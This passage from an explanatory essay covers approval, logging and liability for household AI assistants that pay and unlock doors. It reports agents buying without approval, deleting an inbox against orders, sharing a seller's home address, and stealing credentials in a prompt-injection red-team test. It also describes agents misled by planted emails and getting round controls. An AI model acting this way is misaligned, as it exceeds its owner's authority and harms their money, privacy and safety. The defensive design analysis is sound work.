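A ban on unlocking doors can also lead such an owner to give the assistant more authority than a narrow permission to unlock would. To let the replacement care worker in, they could give the assistant the password to the lock maker's website, where it can add people as well as open the door, or install one of the bridge programs that give agents full control of smart locks.

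A better exception would keep the decision with the owner. The assistant turns the spoken request into an unlock command, and ordinary software holds the command until the owner confirms it with a control they can use, such as a switch on the wheelchair or a large button beside the bed. The software could also reject any command that doesn't arrive within two minutes of someone ringing the bell, and relock the door after thirty seconds. A planted email at 3 am could then open the door only if an accomplice rang the bell and the owner confirmed the command.

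This works only if the assistant can't press the switch itself. Some disabled people may use an assistant to operate all their other devices, and a confirmation on a screen the assistant controls adds no protection. A relative who can see the doorbell camera could confirm instead. If nobody is available and the owner can't use any separate switch, they have to choose between accepting the risk and depending on other people for every unplanned visitor. An owner who lives alone can reasonably accept the risk, but in a shared home the other residents should have a say.

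So a ban is a sensible default for outside agents, but it shouldn't be the only setting a platform offers. Google's older rule provides a possible exception, since it permits unlocking after a check on a secured phone. That rule also allows unlocking without the check, which would be much riskier with an agent that reads email.

Even with an exception, the assistant shouldn't be the only way into the home of someone who depends on care. Google prohibits apps built on its Home APIs from offering emergency or life-safety services that need uninterrupted notifications. The care workers' own door codes, or a key in a locked box outside, will still work when the internet connection fails.

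## What counts as the owner's approval

Many of the limits on payments and doors rely on the owner to confirm an action. The idea is that an assistant that has to ask first can't do anything important against its owner's wishes. This is true only if four conditions hold:

1. Every consequential action triggers a request.
2. The request shows the owner what will actually happen.
3. The owner pays attention to it.
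4. The approval covers only what the owner meant to allow.

If any of these fails, an unwanted action can go through even though the approval system works exactly as its designers intended.

### Actions that never trigger a request

After returning a swimsuit, Annica Benning asked her Instinct agent to suggest alternatives from the same site. Mint reports that Instinct sent her a link to approve its choice. Benning says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming the purchase and couldn't cancel the order. She says Instinct sends an approval link for anything it buys with a credit card, and that this purchase used store credit.

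The household assistant can also spend store credit without the owner's approval, although spending $60 of credit costs the owner as much as a $60 card payment. To prevent this, the assistant's maker or the shop has to require approval for the order itself, however the assistant pays.

Some commitments involve no payment at first. Instinct also booked Benning a restaurant table for a night when she had other plans, although the agent already had that information. Cancelling could have cost $50 a head, but the restaurant agreed not to charge her. A rule covering all payments would not have applied to this booking, because the possible charge came from the terms the assistant accepted.

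UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, sorts actions by their consequences and whether anyone can reverse them. An agent may read files without asking, but it needs approval of the exact content before it sends an email. Deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. This is a better basis than the payment method for deciding when to request approval, but someone still has to classify every action correctly. It's safer for the owner to list the harmless actions and have the assistant ask about everything else. If the owner forgets to list something, the result is then an unnecessary question rather than an unwanted purchase.

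Software outside the model also has to enforce the request for confirmation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

A request for the owner's approval can come too late, even when the system enforces it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer opened a folder that an attacker had prepared. Claude Code read the folder's settings while starting up and ran a command it found there before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer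 before reading the settings.

### Whether the owner sees the real action

With Link, the assistant writes the description that the owner reads before approving a purchase. The owner can rely on the amount but not always on the description, because a hijacked assistant can describe a basket of gift cards as the family's usual weekly groceries.

AP2 avoids this because its trusted surface, which shows the owner the purchase, can't be a language model. Meta's Muse also keeps the model out of the display. Sentinel, the component that checks Muse's actions, sends requests to the owner without passing them through the model, according to a WIRED article republished by Fast Feed. A planted email might still lead Muse to propose a bad purchase, but it can't make Muse reword the request. Some text on the screen may still come from outsiders, such as a product name chosen by the seller.

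An accurate request can also be impossible to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files and found that the approval request was uninformative in 31 of them, usually because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Some products show even less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of "Allow this action?" with no context.

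Anthropic concluded that users of Cowork, its agent for general office work, shouldn't have to judge computer commands, so it runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has selected.

An owner can understand and approve each request without seeing what the requests add up to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable in isolation and still complete something the user forbade. Suppose the owner doesn't want the plumber left alone in the house. On Friday the assistant asks to confirm the plumber for Tuesday between 2 and 4 pm, and on Sunday it asks to move the owner's dentist appointment to Tuesday at 3. The owner could easily approve both without noticing the conflict. For the second request to be useful, the assistant would have to mention the plumber in it.

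### Tying an approval to exact details

Reading a request carefully does not protect an owner if the action can change afterwards. EU payment law addresses this for most remote electronic payments through a requirement called dynamic linking. Since September 2019, Delegated Regulation 2018/389 has required payment providers to show the payer the amount and the payee. The code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code.

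The regulation leaves the method to the provider. One option is to compute the code with an HMAC, the keyed fingerprint that macaroons also use:

*code* = HMAC(*K*, amount, payee, one-time number)

Here *K* is a secret key that the bank shares with the owner's banking app. If the owner approves €92 to a grocery shop and malicious software substitutes another payee, the bank computes a different code and rejects the payment. The rule also addresses the second condition, because it requires the provider to protect the displayed amount and payee from tampering.

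Dynamic linking covers the amount and the payee but not the goods, so a different €92 basket from the same shop would pass. AP2 prevents this with a hash of the signed basket. Dynamic linking also can't establish who entered the code. If the bank texts the code and the assistant can read the owner's texts, the assistant can approve its own payment.

UT Austin extends the same idea to actions of any kind. The agent first prepares an exact description of the action, including its targets, its timing and the conditions that must hold, without carrying it out. Software computes a hash of this description, and the owner's approval contains that hash, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a random number that works once. Just before the action, the software checks the approval again. If the owner approved description *m* at time *t*₀, the software may carry out *m*′ at time *t* only if

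H(*m*′) = H(*m*), *t* < *t*₀ + 15 minutes,

the random number is unused, and every condition still holds.

For the plumber, the description would list the front door, the date, the hours (2 to 4 pm) and the phone number that receives the code, with the condition that the appointment is still in the calendar. Changing 4 pm to 4 am would change the hash. If the plumber cancelled ten minutes after the approval, the hash would still match but the condition would fail.

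The drawback is that harmless changes also void the approval. If the price of eggs rises by 20 cents before the order goes through, the owner has to approve the basket again. They can avoid this by approving a range, such as any total up to $95, but the assistant can then spend the difference on something else.

### How closely owners read the requests

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. That rate can't show whether users were careless unless we also know how many of the requests deserved approval. If 70 out of 1,000 requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%, but so would someone who refused 70 at random and let about 65 of the bad ones through.

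The figure also comes from a coding tool, whose users are mostly programmers. Anthropic says that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, and that this "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Its usage data are more ambiguous. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so they may have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. A programmer at a screen can do that, but an owner can't if the assistant shops while they are asleep.

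There is more direct evidence that approval requests can drive people to stop reading them altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions automatically. Some users do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Yan's experiment, from August 2026, comes closest to measuring how often people approve the wrong thing. It had 113 participants without professional software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review them automatically. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories:

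- spending money;
- sending or publishing information;
- deleting something;
- accessing private information.

The group that set rules did worst. The share of excessive actions it blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than for the group that decided on each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than for the automated reviewer.

The 140 rules came from 35 people, who together faced 245 excessive actions and allowed 148 of them (60%). The differences between groups imply that people who decided on every action allowed about 40% of such actions, and the automated reviewer about 46%.

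Most of the rule-setters' mistakes were explicit approvals. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the day, and they approved 133 of the 148 actions by hand. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

Fatigue probably doesn't fully explain the approvals, since 18 requests aren't many. Participants weren't risking their own money, and some may have liked the extra actions. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which feature made the rule-setters approve more. But it does show that asking people about an excessive action often fails to stop it, even on their first day with the system.

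Products that learn from past approvals can turn careless ones into a lasting permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle agents' requests. They recommend against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. For example, if an assistant stops asking about groceries after twenty quick approvals, it may be relying on approvals the owner gave only because they were busy.

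An attentive owner can also be deceived before any request appears. In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a check on whether the user wanted the action would find nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the theft.

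### What "always" allowed Muse to do

Muse has one of the more carefully designed approval systems among consumer assistants. Each owner has a separate virtual machine, which also holds their data. Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse but is isolated from it at the system level, and it must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. In SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), a Meta vice president says the agent can't override Sentinel.

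When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel checks whether a policy from the owner or Meta's own system covers it. If a policy permits the action, it goes ahead. Otherwise, Sentinel blocks it or asks the owner. Meta says that Muse asks by default before sending an email or making a purchase.

Mathrubhumi English reports that prompt injection sometimes got past Muse's safeguards in tests before launch. Meta's policy forbids its staff from looking at what is on an owner's machine, but they technically could. At launch, Meta planned to release a version by the end of 2026 in which only the owner would hold the encryption key.

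None of these weaknesses seems to have caused Muse's best-known mistake. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. They included a keyboard priced at CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Muse offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always", and he chose "Allow Always".

A buyer named Usman asked about the keyboard. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed on a price with him and sent him Robb's home address. Usman arrived at about 9:15 pm with his wife and daughter. Twelve minutes later he got the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!" He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent an apology in Robb's name, and Robb learned of the sale only late that night.

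Robb first said he had never given Muse permission to share his address. After going through the records with Meta, he added that he had allowed automatic replies to buyers. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* explains that these replies used a template containing the pickup address he had entered. He had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer.

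Muse's explanation to Robb, which Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) repeats from the Guardian, was that he had separately supplied a pickup location and approved automatic replies, and that it had wrongly combined the two into permission to send the address. This is plausible, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because a model can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect the real cause.

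David Singleton, who leads engineering on Muse, initially replied that Meta's investigations of similar reports had consistently found Muse following direct instructions and asking for permission correctly, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. Mint reports that Meta later said Muse had not breached its privacy controls, and that the company would make the permission prompt clearer. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Meta did admit a separate error, in which Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his set minimum for another item.

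Meta and Robb can both be right about the keyboard. If Robb had allowed Muse to message buyers, Sentinel had a policy that covered each message. But a message can also accept an offer, disclose an address or arrange a visit, and Robb didn't think he was approving any of these. Like a fixed account scope, the permission covered a type of operation, but the consequences depended on what Muse wrote.

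Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it. He says it gave the address to five people. The standing permission was presumably still in place, because telling the model to stop doesn't withdraw a permission that a separate component enforces. A "stop" from the owner should change the policy in Sentinel as well as the model's instructions.

Refusals can be as ambiguous as approvals. If an owner refuses an order from an expensive grocery shop, the assistant may reasonably try a cheaper shop. But if the owner refuses to let it share their address with a buyer, they probably don't want it to try again with the next buyer. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

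### Remedies and what they cost the owner

Several approaches improve on a choice between endless requests and "always". The table shows how each could have worked in Robb's sale.

| Remedy | In Robb's sale | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer but more serious requests | Muse answers questions alone but asks before accepting an offer or sending the address | Small mistakes go through unseen |
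| Batching | Robb reviews all the day's offers in the evening | Buyers wait, and a bad offer is easier to miss in a long list |
| Limits on "always" | "Always" covers questions about the item and nothing else | More choices to make at setup |
| Expiry | The permission ends when the keyboard sells, or after a week | Renewing it means more requests |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | Muse notifies Robb an hour before it sends the address | Slower sales, and no protection if he misses the notice |
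| Automated review | A second model compares each reply with what Robb asked for | Dependence on a reviewer he may not control |

Asking for approval less often can prevent more serious mistakes, but it lets more minor ones through. Suppose an assistant takes 20 actions a day, of which 2 are serious, and one action in 100 is unwanted. That makes 73 unwanted actions a year, about 7 of them serious. If the assistant asks about everything and the owner catches 60% of the unwanted actions, roughly the rate in Yan's first group, 29 go through, including 3 serious ones. If it asks only about serious actions and the owner catches 90% of the unwanted ones, fewer than one serious unwanted action goes through a year, but all 66 minor ones do.

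For most owners that is a good trade, provided the small mistakes are small. Meta's executives made a similar argument for Muse's design, telling Axios that constant requests can lead people to approve reflexively. But the 90% is an assumption, and in Yan's experiment, the people who received fewer requests approved more of the excessive actions.

The safest way to reduce approval requests is to limit what the assistant can do without approval. Anthropic cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84% by letting the agent work freely inside a restricted area, with no network access by default. A household assistant could fill a grocery basket without asking and need approval only to place the order. This approach depends on someone setting the boundary correctly.

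One request for approval can cover a whole shopping list or plan. Dynamic linking similarly allows one code for a batch of payments, tied to the total and the named payees. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end. An owner who sees only the finished plan may accept a poor choice of shop because changing it would mean starting again.

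**Limits on "always" approvals.** European payment rules let a bank skip authentication for remote payments of up to €30, but only until they reach €100 in total or five in a row, depending on which the bank counts. A payer can also keep a list of trusted payees, but adding one requires authentication. An owner's "always" approval could have similar limits, with a maximum per action, a running total and a new approval for any extension. Such limits are harder to set for messages than for payments, because software can't add up disclosures as it adds up euros. A fixed rule against sending the home address would be simpler.

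A waiting period suits an owner who usually agrees and only occasionally wants to intervene. However, it treats silence as consent, and UT Austin's slides warn against treating an approver's unavailability as permission. An owner may accept that risk for a grocery order that the shop can still cancel. Letting a door open unless someone objects within an hour is a bad idea, since the owner may be asleep or on a plane.

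An automated reviewer can check every action without getting tired, but it misses some. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they happen, so roughly one in six gets through. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents and found that an automated reviewer was often the only alternative to approving actions by hand. It also notes that users may have little or no control over that reviewer.

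A reviewer could instead decide only which actions need the owner's attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls this risk-adaptive screening and describes it as the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, but reports no product using it as of May 2026. For payments and doors, the reviewer should be able to block an action or refer it to the owner, but not approve one that a fixed rule holds back. Its mistakes would then lead to extra requests or a missed warning for the owner, but would not give the assistant new authority.

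## Records that let an owner check and contest what was done

Approval requests and automated reviewers both let some unwanted actions through. To get a wrong charge refunded or a stray door code deleted, the owner first has to find out what the assistant did. People use "audit trail" for at least four kinds of record, which differ mainly in who writes them. If the owner of the household finds an unfamiliar $60 payment to a plumber on a card statement, they could look at any of these:

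| Record | Who writes it | What it can prove | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own account | The model | Only how the assistant now describes the payment | Anything |
| Log at the enforcement point | The software that checks each action | Which requests the software allowed or refused, and under which rule | Actions that took another route |
| Receipt | A shop, payment provider or device | What that party accepted or refused | What the owner wanted |
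| Check of the resulting state | The owner, or software acting for them | How things stand now | Who caused it, and anything since reversed |

A log can be accurate and still unhelpful. For example, when the Instinct agent took a Luma login code from a user's mailbox, a log might have recorded only that the agent read the mail, which the user had presumably allowed.

A receipt needs a signature that the owner's software can check, because anyone can send an email that looks like an order confirmation.

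An owner can find changes that are missing from the log by checking the current state of devices and accounts. If a misled assistant adds a permanent door code through the lock maker's website, the owner can find it by comparing today's list of codes with last week's. But this check won't reveal a change that the assistant has already reversed, such as unlocking a door at 3:00 am and locking it again at 3:05.

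### Why the assistant's explanation is weak evidence

When an owner asks why the assistant paid the plumber, the model writes a new answer from whatever text it has at that moment instead of looking up a stored reason. The session may no longer contain the email that led to the payment, or the company may have replaced the model since then. If the email contained planted instructions and is still in the session, those instructions can shape the explanation too.

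After Muse gave Matt Robb's address to a buyer, Robb still had to go through the records with Meta to find out what he had allowed. Disputes are usually about what the user authorized, and models can also overstate this, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 occasionally did.

An explanation can still save time. If the assistant says that the plumber asked for a deposit by email, the owner knows which email to open.

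### What a log entry should contain

A useful entry records who granted the authority, the task, the exact action, the rule or approval that allowed it, the result, and any override. Suppose the owner has given the assistant an emergency spending override of $400 a month and is on a flight when the plumber asks for a refundable deposit. The entry might read:

| Field | Entry 214 |
|---|---|
| Time | Monday, November 30, 2026, 9:42 am |
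| Authority | Owner's grant of March 3: request card payments |
| Agent | Household assistant, no helper involved |
| Task | Have the plumber let in on Tuesday, 2 to 4 pm |
| Exact action | Pay $60.00 by card to Hartley Plumbing |
| Normal rule | Owner must approve; request sent 9:10, no reply by 9:40 |
| Override | Emergency spending; $340 left this month |
| Reason, in the assistant's words | "The plumber will release the slot at 10 am." |
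| Outside text read | Email received at 8:55 am |
| Result | Accepted; payment receipt attached |

The assistant's reason for the override has its own field so that nobody mistakes it for something the software verified, such as the fact that the owner hadn't replied for half an hour. After landing, the owner may decide that losing an appointment isn't an emergency and narrow the override.

The enforcement point should record the payee and amount from the request it sends, because the model could summarize a payment to someone else as "paid the plumber". It should start the entry before acting and add the result afterwards, so that if the software crashes in between, the owner can see the unfinished entry and check whether the payment went through. It should also log refused requests, since a run of them may be the first sign that an agent is trying to get around a control.

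### Making alterations visible

Someone who can edit the log could change $60 to $16. A hash chain makes this detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Changing entry 214 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy stored in entry 215. But anyone who controls the whole log can recompute all the later hashes in moments, so the chain helps only if somebody else holds a recent hash. If the log software sends the latest hash to the owner's phone every night, an altered log will no longer produce the saved hash.

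If the log's hash is sent only once a night, someone could still alter that day's entries before it goes out, or delete the last few and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. Sending a hash after every payment, new door code or override removes most of this risk. Append-only storage adds a different protection by letting the log software add entries but not change or delete them.

A hash chain can't detect an action that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start, such as $60 for a payment of $600. To find these, the owner or a program has to compare the log with receipts and bank statements. A charge without an entry means the assistant, or someone else, paid by a route that bypasses the enforcement point. An entry without a receipt may be a failed payment or a false record.

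The assistant must not be able to edit the log. The assistant's maker will often run the enforcement point and keep the log, but the maker also has an interest in how a complaint turns out. An owner who saves hashes of the log entries can show whether the maker's records have changed since. The owner has an interest too, particularly when asking for a refund, so a bank will have more reason to trust the log if an outside party received the hashes when the entries were made.

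### Tracing an action through several agents

When an assistant passes work to helper agents, the log also has to show which of them acted. Dantuluri and Sundi set five security goals for systems in which agents delegate to other agents:

1. A hijacked agent can't exceed the authority delegated to it.
2. Each handover can only narrow that authority.
3. A stolen credential doesn't work outside the program that received it.
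4. Someone can promptly revoke a compromised agent's authority.
5. Every privileged action is traceable to a chain of delegation.

Their broker gives each agent its own identity. At every handover it issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the receiving agent. Every tool call passes through the broker, which adds the chain of delegation to a log. If the household's price-comparison helper tried to place an order, the broker would block the order and log the helper, the assistant that delegated to it and the owner's original grant.

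Dantuluri and Sundi first tested an ordinary setup with one broad credential and a model that decides for itself what it may do. All four of their attacks succeeded: misusing an agent's legitimate authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions and taking over a helper. The broker blocked all four. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as using a token derived from a revoked one, and rejected 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

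In a further test, an attacker who could impersonate an agent as well as steal its token was able to use that token, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected. The log would then presumably name the wrong agent.

These results support the first three goals better than the last two. None of the 11 attacks targeted the log, and the study doesn't report how long a revocation takes to reach every enforcement point. The agents also followed scripts instead of running on a live model. Three widely used agent frameworks and the MCP authorization standard all lacked a complete, tamper-evident log by default, so developers can't count on their tools to provide one.

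Even a perfect chain shows whose authority an action used but not whose words prompted it. If a planted email makes the assistant order the wrong groceries within its limit, the chain leads back to the owner, so entry 214 also lists the outside text the assistant had read.

### Checking AP2 receipts in a dispute

In AP2, mandates state what an assistant may buy and pay, and receipts record how the other parties responded. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop returns a checkout receipt once it has accepted or rejected the basket, and the payment processor returns a signed payment receipt. If the owner disputes a $92 grocery order, whoever examines it has to do the following:

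1. Verify the checkout mandate as the shop should have done, including its signatures and any constraints.
2. Compute the hash of the signed basket afresh from the basket itself.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to this checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate, using the basket hash from the checkout mandate.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this payment mandate.

If the second step gives a different hash, someone has substituted another basket. If the third or fifth step fails, the receipt belongs to another purchase. If all five steps succeed, the basket, the authority and the payment belong to the same purchase.

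According to the specification, the mandates can then serve as evidence of what the user and each party saw. This slightly overstates what they prove, because a screen that displayed the basket wrongly would leave the same signatures as one that displayed it correctly. The $75 coffee grinder that the assistant bought because of a seller's false claim would also pass all five checks. The receipts show that the shop accepted an order but don't show whether the groceries arrived.

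The owner isn't sent either receipt, which is a practical weakness. The checkout receipt goes to the shopping agent, and the payment receipt goes to the agent, the credential provider and sometimes the card network. If a hijacked assistant withholds its copies, the owner has to get part of the evidence from the shop and the rest from a payment company. Version 0.2 has no required retention period for these records and no standard way to retrieve them, so the owner's wallet app should save its own copies.

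Saved copies, put side by side, can also reveal that an assistant has reused one open mandate at several shops.

### From a mistake to its discovery

Withdrawing a permission doesn't always stop the assistant from using it immediately. An enforcement point that looks up the permission every time will refuse the next request. One that trusts a token until it expires may accept requests for as long as the token lasts. If tokens last *L* minutes and the enforcement point fetches a list of withdrawn tokens every *r* minutes, a withdrawn token can remain usable for up to

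min(*L*, *r*) minutes.

With one-hour tokens and a list that updates every five minutes, the delay is at most five minutes, or up to an hour if the updates fail. A browser session may last for weeks. The owner has to cancel scheduled orders and door codes separately.

The log should record when the owner withdrew a permission, when the enforcement point received the withdrawal, and when the assistant last used the permission. Use between the first two times shows a delay in the system, while use after the second shows a fault.

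The owner usually takes much longer to notice a mistake than the software takes to revoke a permission. Suppose the owner reviews the log every *R* days and has a probability *q* of spotting a given error each time. If errors occur at random times, the average time to discovery is

*R*(1/*q* − 1/2) days.

An owner who catches 60% of errors at each review takes an average of 35 days to catch an error with monthly reviews and about 8 with weekly ones. Many owners may never open the log, judging by the neglected logs at the Norwegian hospitals, but a permission that expires after seven days limits the harm even then. Immediate alerts are best reserved for payments, new door codes, changed settings and overrides, and should be sent where the assistant can't reach them.

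### Who pays for a mistaken payment in the United States

Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from US consumer accounts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", such as a card or PIN, until the consumer notifies the bank that this person is no longer authorized to make transfers.

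The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority. The consumer is "fully liable" until they notify the bank. Switching off card payments in the assistant's app does not notify the bank, so the owner should contact the bank too.

The rule's definition of "person" covers people and organizations but doesn't mention software. A bank could defeat the owner's claim by arguing that the owner gave the card to the company running the assistant. If the owner runs an open-source agent on their own computer, the bank could instead win by arguing that the owner made the payment with a tool.

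Sources disagree about whether consumers or banks would bear the losses from unwanted payments by agents. The law firm Goodwin says in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that the law presumes a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave the agent payment credentials, even when the agent exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association also warns that the limits on consumers' liability may not apply to agents. But Lande, in *New Reg E Liability* (2026), warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks have to pay. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

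Fraud by prompt injection is harder still, because the fraudster tricks the assistant rather than the owner. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a consumer tricked by a fraudster into sharing account details has not "furnished" an access device, so the fraudster's transfers remain unauthorized. If the assistant reveals the card number and a thief uses it, the owner can argue that they never gave the thief anything. But if the hijacked assistant makes the payment itself, the bank can reply that the owner gave the assistant the card.

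The terms of Citi, Citizens and PNC now treat what a customer's outside AI agent does as authorized by the customer, even after a mistake or a hack, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that such warnings don't automatically override federal consumer law.

The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* cap a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. But an owner who gave someone the card is liable when that person exceeds their authority, until the owner notifies the card company. Under the rule, "apparent" authority also counts, which may favor the card company if the assistant looked to the shop like an authorized buyer.

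Credit cards give the owner a further remedy, because the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* treats goods "not delivered as agreed" as a billing error. The log can then decide who pays:

| What happened | Likely outcome with a US credit card |
|---|---|
| A thief copies the card number and shops online | The owner owes nothing |
| The owner wanted 2 cartons of milk; the assistant ordered 12 and 12 arrived | The owner pays, unless the shop accepts a return |
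| The assistant ordered 2 cartons and 12 arrived | Billing error |
| The assistant gave the right address and the shop used another | Billing error |

A mistaken milk order can look the same on the doorstep whether the assistant or the shop made the mistake. The owner can tell which by comparing the exact action in the log with the shop's receipt. To dispute the charge, the owner must get written notice to the card company within 60 days after the company sends the first statement showing it. The owner may withhold the disputed amount while the company investigates.

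Store credit probably has less protection. Regulation E excludes store gift cards from its definition of a prepaid account, and an order paid for with store credit never appears on a card statement.

### Europe, and American Express's cover

EU law requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment before disputing who was at fault. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish bank customer who entered her login details on a fake website and lost about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court ruled on October 15 that a bank must refund the customer by the end of the next business day and may then try to recover the money if it can prove gross negligence. The bank may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the authorities.

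This helps an owner only if the payment counts as unauthorised, and the case didn't involve an AI assistant. An owner who approved a payment on their phone after reading the assistant's misleading description may well have authorised it. An owner who pasted a bank password into a chat could get the refund but then face a claim for gross negligence.

The rules on refunds may soon become less favorable to customers. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* reports that a new Payment Services Regulation, due for a final vote on December 14, would let a bank delay a refund if it has objective grounds to suspect gross negligence. The regulation would also require banks to offer a dashboard where customers can withdraw the access they have given to other services. Most of it won't apply until late 2028 or 2029. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework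 covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

American Express has taken a different approach, promising to cover some mistakes by AI agents. It announced the cover on April 14, as Fortune (2026) reported. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* apply to US cards and set several conditions:

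- the agent is registered with American Express and uses its software;
- the agent has sent American Express the purchase instruction that the cardholder confirmed;
- the purchase differs from that instruction;
- the cardholder has started a return with the shop, where possible.

The cover includes the full price and other reasonable charges caused by the error. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. An owner who confirmed "2 cartons of milk" and received 12 would have a good claim. If the instruction was "restock the kitchen", an error would be hard to verify. Buying a $75 grinder follows an instruction to spend up to $80.

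It is unclear whether owners can already claim on the American Express cover. The company says it will offer the cover in the future, but Kiplinger wrote in November that American Express was the only card provider currently offering such protection. Kiplinger also suggests giving an agent a separate checking account with a small balance, which limits the loss whatever the law turns out to be.

Checking or contesting an assistant's action requires a record of what the owner asked for. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A signed mandate or a confirmed instruction fills that gap much better than a chat transcript that only the assistant's maker holds.

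### Logging without watching the household

A more complete log also reveals more about the household. A few months of entries could show when the house is empty, what medicine someone orders and who visits. The assistant shouldn't be able to search the full log, because an email with planted instructions could then make it send those details to a stranger.

The owner can delete old details without breaking the hash chain if the chain contains only a fingerprint of each entry:

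*f*ₙ = H(details of entry *n*, random number)

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *f*ₙ)

The random number, which the software stores and deletes with the details, keeps anyone from guessing a phone number or door code from its fingerprint. The owner can also show a bank the details of entry 214 and only the fingerprints of later entries, so the bank can check the payment against a saved hash without learning what else the household bought.

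Details of each payment need to be kept for as long as the owner can dispute it. A US credit card charge may take a month to appear on a monthly statement, and the owner then has 60 days to object, so about 100 days is a sensible minimum. Records of harmless reads, such as a search for the plumber's email, can be deleted much sooner unless they led to a payment or a door code.

The log should record that the assistant issued a code to the plumber but not every time a lodger comes home, to protect other residents' privacy. If something goes missing after the plumber's visit, the owner can check the lock's own record for uses of that code between 2 and 4 pm. Residents should also be able to see the entries about them, because a controlling partner could otherwise use a log meant for checking the assistant to track everyone else.
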